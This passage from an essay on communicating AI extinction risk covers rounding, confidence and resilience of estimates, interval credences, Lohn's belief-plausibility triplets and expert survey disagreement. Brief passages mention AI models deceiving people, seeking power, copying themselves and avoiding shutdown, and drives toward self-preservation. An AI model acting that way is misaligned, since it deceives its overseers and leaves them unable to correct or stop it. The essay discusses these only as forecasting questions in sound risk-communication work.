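Numbers have this problem too. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. They also cite evidence that readers interpret a verbal term differently depending on how bad the outcome seems. Using a word without a number is therefore especially risky when describing the chance of extinction, since that is about as bad as an outcome can be.

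### How many digits to keep

Rounding loses information, and a scoring rule can measure the loss. Under the Brier rule, an expert with credence *p* who reports *r* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)². The second term is the penalty for reporting something other than her credence. In the last two rows below, she says "very unlikely" and her listener takes that to mean 5%, the middle of the IPCC's band for the phrase.

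| Her credence | What the listener hears | Expected score without rounding | Cost of rounding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 5% | 0.0484 | 0.000001 | 0.002% |
| 9% | 5% | 0.0819 | 0.0016 | 2% |
| 0.4% | 5% | 0.0040 | 0.0021 | 53% |

Dropping the decimal from 5.1% costs practically nothing. Replacing 0.4% with a word makes the expected score about half as bad again.

Researchers can check a result like this for questions about wars or elections by scoring the original and rounded forecasts against outcomes, but they can't do this for AI extinction. The calculation takes the expert's 0.4% as correct, so it measures how much of her opinion the listener loses, and that opinion may be wrong.

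She should therefore round her estimate to a precision she can defend. If small changes in her premises can more than double the answer, "about 5%" is precise enough, and "5.1%" overstates what she knows. She can keep the decimals in her published working so that other people can check the multiplication. She should not round a very small estimate, such as one in 250, to 0%, because that would leave no room for being wrong.

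### Does a number give a guess false authority?

One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision", and critics of AI risk estimates make a similar complaint. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In it, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people trust a number more than a phrase, even when no reliable method produced the number. They describe experts turning a vague fear into a percentage, which policymakers then turn back into a vague fear. Their example is Lina Khan, who bewildered experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

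If the work that goes into these estimates shows only that some experts are worried, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather the experts said so plainly. They praise the Center for AI Safety's short *Statement on AI Risk* for its bluntness, although they strongly disagree with it.

But Khan's 15% also shows why numbers are useful. If she had said only that she was an optimist, readers wouldn't have known that she saw roughly a one-in-seven chance of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their limit at around 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. Because both sides gave numbers, readers can see how differently they define optimism.

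Carlsmith gives numbers for the same reason, and cites Toby Ord's discussion of the drawbacks of vague risk assessments. Much as happened with Kent's board, two people can both sign a statement that AI poses a "significant risk" when one means 1% and the other means 50%. They may discover the difference only when they have to agree on a policy.

Numbers also make it possible to catch mistakes. One defender of numerical estimates inadvertently made one in an example about someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, she would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her overall estimate. Nobody could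 have found the error if she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "much more worried".

A series of numbers can show a change that a phrase would hide. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their figure rose to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. On 28 January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase that Kent had singled out as a way of avoiding an estimate. The phrase didn't show whether the danger had grown since December. The comparison with AI is limited, because the Ukraine forecasts could soon be checked against events, while a rise in someone's p(doom) may show only that she has changed her mind.

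The critics seem right about how people hear a number, but a vaguer word still expresses a guess and makes it harder to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters for a clear account of the process and evidence behind each forecast, and they name the XPT as a good example. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, so an expert can meet their request and still give a number.

### When to give no number

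The IPCC's guidance supports a more limited case for leaving numbers out. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to match the form of a statement to what they know. If authors can work out a probability, they should give it, preferably as a numerical range rather than a verbal term if there is enough information. If the evidence is limited and experts disagree, they should describe the evidence and the level of agreement without giving a likelihood. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

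By that standard, a panel writing jointly about extinction from AI would likely give no probability. A single expert can still report her own credence, whether or not her colleagues share it.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that some risks already cause documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". They call it "plausible" that AI progress by 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Neither statement gives a probability. They use "plausible" where Kent would have used "possible", to tell readers to prepare for all three outcomes without saying which is most likely.

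The team is generally open to forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, writes in his foreword that this edition draws on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. Cautious wording is understandable in a document that has to represent so many people. But the team hopes, in its summary, that institutions will act in proportion to each risk's severity and likelihood. Nobody could do that from "uncertain but could be severe", because the phrase fits a 0.01% chance as well as a 30% chance.

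A related phrase is "could not rule out". Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The phrase gives no odds, but here it reports a test result that the companies could act on. Without a test, it tells readers little, because it is true of almost anything.

### A model statement

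An expert who does give a number could say something like this. The figures are invented.

> "In my personal judgement as of October 2026, there is about a 4% chance that AI systems acting against their operators' wishes will kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, if companies and governments keep their present safeguards and add none. I could defend anything from 1% to 12%. I estimated the chance of each step that would have to happen and multiplied them. Of those steps, I know least about whether people could regain control after the first serious damage. Nobody can check the figure against past cases, and other people who know the subject give figures well outside my range."

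The first sentence is long because journalists and others may quote it alone. It contains the event, the deadline, the conditions, the number and the fact that this is one person's judgement. The rest explains where the number and the range come from. If she has to be brief, she could say, "My own guess, which nobody can test, is a 4% chance of such a disaster by 2050 if we add no safeguards."

Now take an overconfident statement: "Research shows a 13.7% chance that AI will wipe out humanity." To rewrite it, we have to ask the speaker what she did. Suppose she surveyed 40 colleagues, averaged their answers and thinks the average is somewhat high. She could then say:

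> "I think there is roughly a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 if companies keep competing as they do now. I could defend anything from 3% to 25%. I started from a survey of 40 colleagues, whose answers averaged 13.7%, and went lower because I suspect that the most worried people were most likely to reply. My figure, like their answers, is an opinion."

The decimal survives, but now it describes the survey, which did produce a number that exact.

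An evasive speaker might say, "We can't exclude the possibility that advanced AI will have very serious consequences." He has named no event and no deadline, and he will be right whatever happens. If he says he has no number in mind, a listener can offer him comparisons. Would he be surprised if the chance were above 10%? Would he be surprised if it were below one in 10,000? Suppose his answers settle around 1 in 200 for one particular disaster. His statement becomes:

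> "I think there is about a 1 in 200 chance, or 0.5%, that someone will use AI to cause an outbreak that kills at least a million people by the end of 2035, if present controls stay as they are. Better evidence could easily move me to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. This is a guess from reading studies of how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. I have not worked through the steps."

An expert who cannot choose between one in a million and one in three should use Kent's "possible", without an adjective, and say what they would need to find out before they could give odds.

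## Saying how much evidence stands behind the number

Two engineers each estimate a 10% chance that a new pump will fail in its first year. One bases her estimate on records of 10 similar pumps, of which 1 failed, and the other on records of 1,000, of which 100 failed. The table shows what each should estimate after she hears about one more pump.

| | Records for 10 pumps | Records for 1,000 pumps |
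|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| One more pump fails | 2 ÷ 11 = 18.2% | 101 ÷ 1,001 = 10.1% |
| One more pump survives | 1 ÷ 11 = 9.1% | 100 ÷ 1,001 = 10.0% |

The engineer with 1,000 records would have to hear of 100 failures in a row before her estimate reached 18%.

Both engineers would pay £10 for a ticket worth £100 if the next pump fails, so the difference in their evidence doesn't affect a bet on one pump. It matters if they can wait for more evidence, or if they care about several pumps at once. The chance that the next two pumps both fail is 10% × 18.2%, or 1.8%, for the engineer with 10 records, and 10% × 10.1%, or 1.0%, for the other.

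Two experts who give a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe can also have different amounts of evidence behind that number, but neither has records of past cases to count. If humanity died out, nobody could record it. Most of their evidence is arguments and experiments, which can't be counted in equal units as pumps can. An engineer's estimate also tends to become steadier with each new pump, whereas one discovery about how to control AI could change an expert's estimate a lot, even after years of study.

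An estimate can be steady even when there is hardly any evidence behind it. The philosopher Adam Elga points out in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) that we know very little about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet our credence should clearly be very close to 50%. Almost nothing we are likely to learn would change it.

"I'm not very confident in my 10%" is ambiguous. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence*, separate three things an intelligence analyst might mean by confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much new information would change the estimate. They argue that these can vary independently and matter for decisions in different ways.

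### A separate confidence rating

The IPCC rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. It then assigns the finding one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement should raise the level, though no formula determines it.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors and readers not to treat confidence as a probability. A climate scientist can, for example, have very high confidence that an event is exceptionally unlikely. Their guidance is generally to give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, so a reader who sees a likelihood on its own can assume that the evidence is good. Readers can't assume this when an AI expert gives a 10% chance of extinction, so the expert has to describe the evidence too.

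They also advise authors to rate a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. This would suit many claims about AI. An expert might have medium confidence in her estimate of what would happen if a company built a system much smarter than people, but low confidence in her estimate of whether any company will build one by 2040. If she gave a single rating, readers couldn't tell which estimate needs more work.

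US intelligence analysts also report the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the judgement. Confidence reflects the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, senior officials' questions had shown that such sentences confused them.

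"I have low confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe" sounds like a prediction that it won't. It is clearer to state the probability and the confidence in it separately: "I think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. I have low confidence in that figure because it depends on arguments that nobody has tested."

Confidence ratings are also vague. The National Intelligence University found that people rating confidence always gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, but that some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception by an adversary. *Confident, likely, or both* notes that critics of the IPCC's system find the distinctions between its scales unclear. Even a listener who knows exactly why an expert has low confidence in her 10% estimate can't tell whether it might change to 12% or to 60%.

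### How far new evidence would move the number

An expert can indicate how much evidence stands behind her estimate by stating how resilient it is, meaning how well it would hold up against new evidence or further thought. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) gives the example of someone whose best guess is 0.37 but who is very unsure of it. He thinks she should keep the 0.37 and add that an hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two, or that its standard error is about 0.1. Saying "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" wouldn't tell readers how unsure she is.

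An expert's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average to her present estimate. If she is at 10% and expects to end up at either 20% or 5%, she must think 5% is twice as likely as 20%.

Two experts, Ruth and Omar, might both put the risk at 10% while waiting for the same safety tests. Ruth thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the results will raise her estimate to 22%, and a three-in-four chance that they will lower it to 6%. Omar expects to end up at 9% or 11%, with equal chances. Suppose a government would pay for an expensive safeguard only if the risk was above 15%. The tests could change its decision if it relied on Ruth's estimate, but not if it relied on Omar's.

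A similar problem came up before the 2011 raid on the compound in Pakistan where US officials thought Osama bin Laden might be living. Estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, conclude that analysts can always condense a range into one number. They also conclude that a confidence rating is most useful when it tells the listener how far new information might shift that number. An official who knew how far the estimate might shift could judge whether it was worth watching the compound longer.

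Later revisions to an estimate can prove a claim about its resilience wrong, whereas nobody would survive extinction to check the estimate itself. Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to above 10% in roughly a year. If he had predicted in 2021 that it would stay between 4% and 7%, the change would have shown readers that he was too sure of it.

A resilient estimate can still be a bad one, since someone who ignores all evidence has a very resilient estimate. The expert also needs to say what kind of evidence she has in mind, because an estimate that wouldn't change after another hour's thought might change after a serious accident.

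In a public statement, an expert could say "about 10%, but next year's tests could easily move me to 6% or 22%." This keeps most of what Lewis wants to preserve without implying more precision than the expert has.

### An interval of credences

Some philosophers think that an expert with poor evidence shouldn't have a single credence. Elga gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and a 54% chance that the next object will be toothpaste seems no easier to defend than an 18% chance. On this view, the right response might be an interval such as 10% to 80%.

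The interval describes the person's current view, not where she expects her credence to be next week. She believes the evidence doesn't single out any number inside it. Philosophers call this imprecise probability and usually represent it as a set of probability functions, each a complete and coherent set of credences. New evidence leads the person to update every function in the set, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. If her interval for an AI catastrophe is 1% to 30% and she gets evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, Bayes' rule moves the lower end to about 3% and the upper end to about 56%.

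Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would always have a single credence. He asks us to imagine someone who cares only about money and knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other, on whether the next object is toothpaste.

- *Bet A.* She loses $10 if it is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't.
- *Bet B.* She wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't.

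If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whatever comes out of the bag, so it would be irrational to refuse both. A person with a single credence will never refuse both, because Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60%, Bet B is attractive at any credence above 40%, and every credence meets at least one of those conditions. With an interval of 10% to 80%, however, the expected value of Bet A ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a gain of $10 to a loss of $7.50. If this makes each bet optional, she may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

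A defender of intervals needs a rule that prevents this, and Elga rejects the candidates.

| Proposed rule | Elga's objection |
|---|---|
| Bet as if the midpoint, 45%, were her credence | She must now value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, which is as hard to justify as a credence of exactly 45% |
| After refusing Bet A, narrow the interval to 60–80% | She changes her opinion about the bag without learning anything about it |
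| After refusing Bet A, plan to accept Bet B | She cares only about money, so breaking a plan costs her nothing |
| Allow either refusal, but not both together | Whether she may refuse Bet B depends on an earlier offer that no longer affects what she can win |

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires in a series of choices, and that a person with imprecise credences can choose reasonably. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that at least one imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle.

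The disagreement is largely about whether a person may take her earlier choices into account. If she considers both bets together, she can see that taking both beats refusing both at every credence in her interval, so she can rule out refusing both from the start. This seems reasonable to practical people, who often judge a series of decisions by its total result. But it helps only when there is a series. If someone offers her Bet B alone, her interval still doesn't tell her whether to take it.

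### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes another way to separate what an expert knows from what she doesn't. Lohn is a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the brief in May. He borrows two quantities from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics, and explains them with a die.

Suppose you are about to roll a six-sided die and have seen only three of its sides. One has a star, and two are blank.

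- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a star. You know of one star among six sides, so it is 1/6, or 17%.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after you remove the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so it is 4/6, or 67%.
- *Probability* is 1/3, or 33%, if you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen.

Belief in a star and Belief in a blank can add up to less than 100%, because the remainder is ignorance. Lohn makes the same point with a murder witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard. Her testimony supports an 80% Belief in his guilt but not a 20% Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, the jury learns nothing from it either way.

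Lohn writes an expert's view of AI risk as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, *N* is her certainty that there won't, and *I* is her ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in a catastrophe is *C*, and its Plausibility is *C* + *I*. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

A stated probability of 25% fits many triplets, including [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Experts who give these two triplets both find three times as much reason to expect safety as catastrophe, but the first thinks she knows everything relevant and the second thinks she knows almost nothing. Plausibility is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

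Lohn chose 25% because it is, by his account, the concerned group's estimate in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. He gives the sceptics' estimate as 0.1%. (The figures quoted earlier from that project were 20% and 0.12%.) He shows that both groups could have the same Belief, since triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics would produce 25% and 0.1%. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe but not about the case against it. Lohn doubts this happened, because the arguments that persuaded the two groups suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but we can't tell because nobody asked them for triplets.

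He also allows an analyst to discount an expert. If she gives [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers her only 30% reliable, the analyst multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Belief falls from 20% to 6%, while Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%. Plausibility rises without any new evidence of danger, because the discount cuts the weight against catastrophe from 0.8 to 0.24.

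### Getting a probability back out

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the rule *p* = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*), which ignores *I*. In a footnote, he adds that a Bayesian can treat ignorance as a uniform prior, a starting probability of 50%. That suggests a different rule, which splits the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The table compares the two rules.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*) | Ignorance split evenly |
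|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], the die | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The two rules agree only for the expert with no ignorance. For the expert who knows almost nothing, Lohn's rule gives 25% and the even split gives about 50%. To reach 25%, a Bayesian who started at 50% would need evidence that is three times as likely in a safe world as in an unsafe one, and someone who is 99.6% ignorant doesn't seem to have evidence that strong.

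Lohn's rule is also very sensitive to small changes in the triplet when ignorance is high. If the same expert raises *C* from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers her ignorance to match, her probability jumps from 25% to 40%. The last row of the table is Lohn's triplet for an expert who says "25%" but means Belief, with no evidence against a catastrophe. His rule would turn her view into certainty that a catastrophe is coming.

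Splitting the ignorance evenly isn't a good general solution either. It gives catastrophe 50% if we divide the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe, but two-thirds if we divide it into extinction, a lesser catastrophe and neither. We can't tell from the triplet which division to use. We need a judgement about what the missing evidence would probably show, and an ordinary credence already includes that judgement.

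The main Bayesian objection to the proposal is that some credence guides the decision anyway, so it is better to state it openly. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the risk is above 5%. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is compatible with any risk from 0.1% to 99.7%, so it can't settle whether to buy the safeguard. A government that buys it acts as if the risk were above 5%, and one that refuses acts as if it were below. Lohn can accept much of this, since he wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities as well as triplets.

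Belief and Plausibility are also hard to obtain. With the die, you can count the unseen sides, but an AI expert doesn't know how many sides there are. Lohn admits that the new quantities are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. He thinks they might be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of her claims. His main aim is to make risk easier to understand and discuss.

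Even there, the familiar words may mislead readers. Lohn sees an advantage in the fact that people already use "belief" and "plausibility", but a newspaper reader who saw extinction described as "99.7% plausible" would probably think that experts were almost sure of it. He expects high Plausibility figures to encourage stronger policy. If they do so because readers mistake ignorance for evidence, that would be a reason not to publish them.

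### Two more questions

Lohn's practical recommendation doesn't depend on the triplet. After asking an expert how likely a catastrophe is, he would have policymakers ask two further questions:

1. How certain are you that it will happen, or how strong is the evidence that it will?
2. How certain are you that it won't happen, or how strong is the evidence that it won't?

The versions about evidence are more useful, because an expert can answer them with reasons instead of two more numbers that nobody can check. Take the expert who gave a 4% chance that AI systems acting against their operators' wishes will kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, if nobody adds safeguards. She could answer both questions and add how resilient her estimate is:

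> "The evidence is weak both for and against it happening. Laboratory studies show that AI models can deceive people under some conditions, but nobody has shown that a system could keep control once people tried to stop it. We know how to shut down the systems we have tested, but they are much less capable than the ones I worry about. My 4% depends mostly on my guess about those future systems. I think there is a one-in-four chance that tests by 2028 will show that our training methods don't stop models from seeking power, which would raise my estimate to about 7%. If the tests show that the methods work, I would lower it to about 3%."

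## Weighing experts who disagree

An expert's carefully stated estimate can still be a hundred times higher than a colleague's. Any two individuals may have unusual views, so a listener should start with the answers of whole groups.

| Who answered | When | Event and deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the XPT | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the XPT | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
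| Concerned group, adversarial collaboration | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, adversarial collaboration | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, from a survey with 1,580 respondents | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, no deadline | 10% |

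AI Impacts collected the answers in the last row for its latest survey and published them more than 18 months later, in September 2026. The mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, which can make a median jump. If 51 people say 5% and 50 say 10%, the median is 5%. If one person switches from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

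The broader definition and the missing deadline may explain why the researchers' 10% is higher than the XPT experts' 3%. They don't explain the gaps inside the XPT (a factor of about 8) or the adversarial collaboration (about 170), because in each study both sides answered the same question.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Experts may disagree partly because many AI researchers haven't read much about AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers in machine learning. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew less about it were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with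 its premises.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² = 0.053). The sample also included about ten safety researchers, who knew the concepts best and worried most, and they may be responsible for much of the correlation. Causation could also run the other way. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the basic argument unconvincing may stop reading before they learn the vocabulary.

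Field also tested the explanation more directly in an experiment. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, including a summary of the case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the choice of passage made little difference. The test was weak, since the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

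The survey is more useful for showing which opinions go together. Some experts see future AI as a tool that people can always switch off. Others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. People in the first group generally want to build advanced AI sooner and think the risks are overstated. Someone who hears two very different estimates could ask both experts whether they expect an off switch to work, and why.

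Experts may also agree more than their slogans suggest. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but often hears colleagues put it at 20% could easily agree with both.

### Eight weeks of argument

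The adversarial collaboration gave people far more time. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31.

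The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the other side's arguments weren't why they changed their estimates. The final medians are equivalent to odds of about 1 to 830 and 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, a typical sceptic would reach 20% only after seeing evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe was coming than if it wasn't.

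Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of the disagreement. The institute then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a median sceptic and a median concerned participant by only about 1.2 percentage points.

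An example with invented numbers shows why even a good crux does so little.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 20% | 60% |
| Estimate if they find them | 0.4% | 24% |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.05% | 14% |

Both people are coherent, since each one's two future estimates average to the present one. The gap between them is now 19.9 points. It grows to 23.6 if the testers find the abilities and shrinks to about 14 if they don't. An observer who puts the chance of finding them at 40% would expect a gap of 17.8 points, so the test narrows the gap by about two points on average. This happens only because the two people disagree about what the testers will find. If both had also put the chance at 40%, neither estimate would change on average, so the average gap would stay the same.

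The unit used to measure the disagreement also matters. If the testers find the abilities, the gap grows in percentage points, but the ratio between the two people's odds falls from about 200 to about 80. The sceptic more than triples her estimate, a large concession that a chart in percentage points would barely show.

The two groups would also learn from different discoveries. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics' best cruxes were about deadly technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The near-term economic effects of AI, though much discussed, were not a strong crux for either group.

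The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long after powerful AI arrives this would happen.

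This stems from the groups' different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when more intelligent species arrive, less intelligent ones often go extinct, as large mammals did when humans reached new continents. The concerned group also trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. The institute treats this as a difference in worldview, but a reader of its summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue in steps, whatever kind of argument she usually prefers.

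The collaboration shows that more discussion may not help much, even between patient people who understand each other. We can't infer from it how divided experts are in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

### Whose judgement counts as expert?

Researchers define "expert" in different ways. AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Field accepted anyone with a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role. Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with two years in a relevant job, including in policy. A paper on image recognition is good evidence that its author understands image recognition, but little evidence of what they know about pandemics or military strategy.

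People who favour the AI experts' estimates over the superforecasters' argue that AI is unusually technical. Anyone who reads the news has a rough idea of how countries behave, and can look up how often wars happen. Fewer people know how developers train an AI system, and there are no base rates to consult. People who favour the superforecasters reply that extinction through AI would involve a struggle by AI systems against governments, armies and hospitals, and that machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of how it would end.

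Each argument seems right about a different step. A listener could rely on machine-learning and safety researchers to judge how hard it is to build a system that doesn't seek power, and on specialists in security, public health and forecasting to judge whether people could contain the damage.

A reader should check that each specialist is answering the conditional question, which is about an AI much better at biology than the specialist. The doubts about an AI-made virus that Eric Xing expressed to Scripps News are strong evidence about what present systems and ordinary criminals could do, but weaker evidence about the much more capable system that Thomas Larsen and Nate Soares have in mind. Xing's training alone doesn't settle the question, though he could still be right, since intelligence may not make up for missing equipment and slow experiments.

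### Biases in both directions

People choose their field partly because of what they already believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the surveys' risk estimates, because a researcher who expects very powerful AI may expect great benefits, great danger or both. Those who worry most may move into safety research, where their views get more attention, or leave AI and no longer be surveyed.

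People who attend an event can be even more self-selected than members of a profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. The organisers had adapted their question from one that researchers answered in 2023, with a mean of 16.2%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

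AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and got replies to about 10%. Among those who replied, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that unconcerned researchers may not have bothered to open the previous round's survey. If the same happened in the latest round, the 51% figure could overstate concern among all the researchers invited.

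| Assumption about who replied | Share of all invited researchers who would say at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Nobody who ignored the survey would say so | 5% |
| People who would say so were twice as likely to reply | 34% |
| They were equally likely to reply | 51% |
| They were half as likely to reply | 68% |
| Everybody who ignored the survey would say so | 95% |

The extreme rows are very unlikely. In the previous round, the survey's researchers found that most groups they compared had replied at similar rates, but the worried members of each group may still have replied more often. Even if worried people were twice as likely to reply, about a third of the field would give at least a 10% chance. The survey therefore supports calling this a common view, but not the majority view.

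The survey also seems to include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Its questions may also raise the estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts found that different wordings gave similar answers, but all of them asked about extinction or something close to it, so the comparison doesn't show whether raising the subject affects the answers.

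Survey results also differ on how fast researchers want AI to progress. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress over the next five years and 34% preferred faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Opinion may have shifted in two years, or the results may differ because the samples and questions differed.

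*Group identity.* In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement takes AI risk seriously, so its members may have picked up high estimates from each other, or they may have joined because their estimates were already high. Low estimates in sceptical circles may have the same two explanations. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

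Reputation can also bias estimates in either direction. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it painful to conclude that one was never likely. A forecaster known for calm judgement might be embarrassed to say 30%. One XPT participant, who gave 22%, suspected that others saw earlier estimates of 5% and 10% as the pessimists' position and didn't want to look more extreme.

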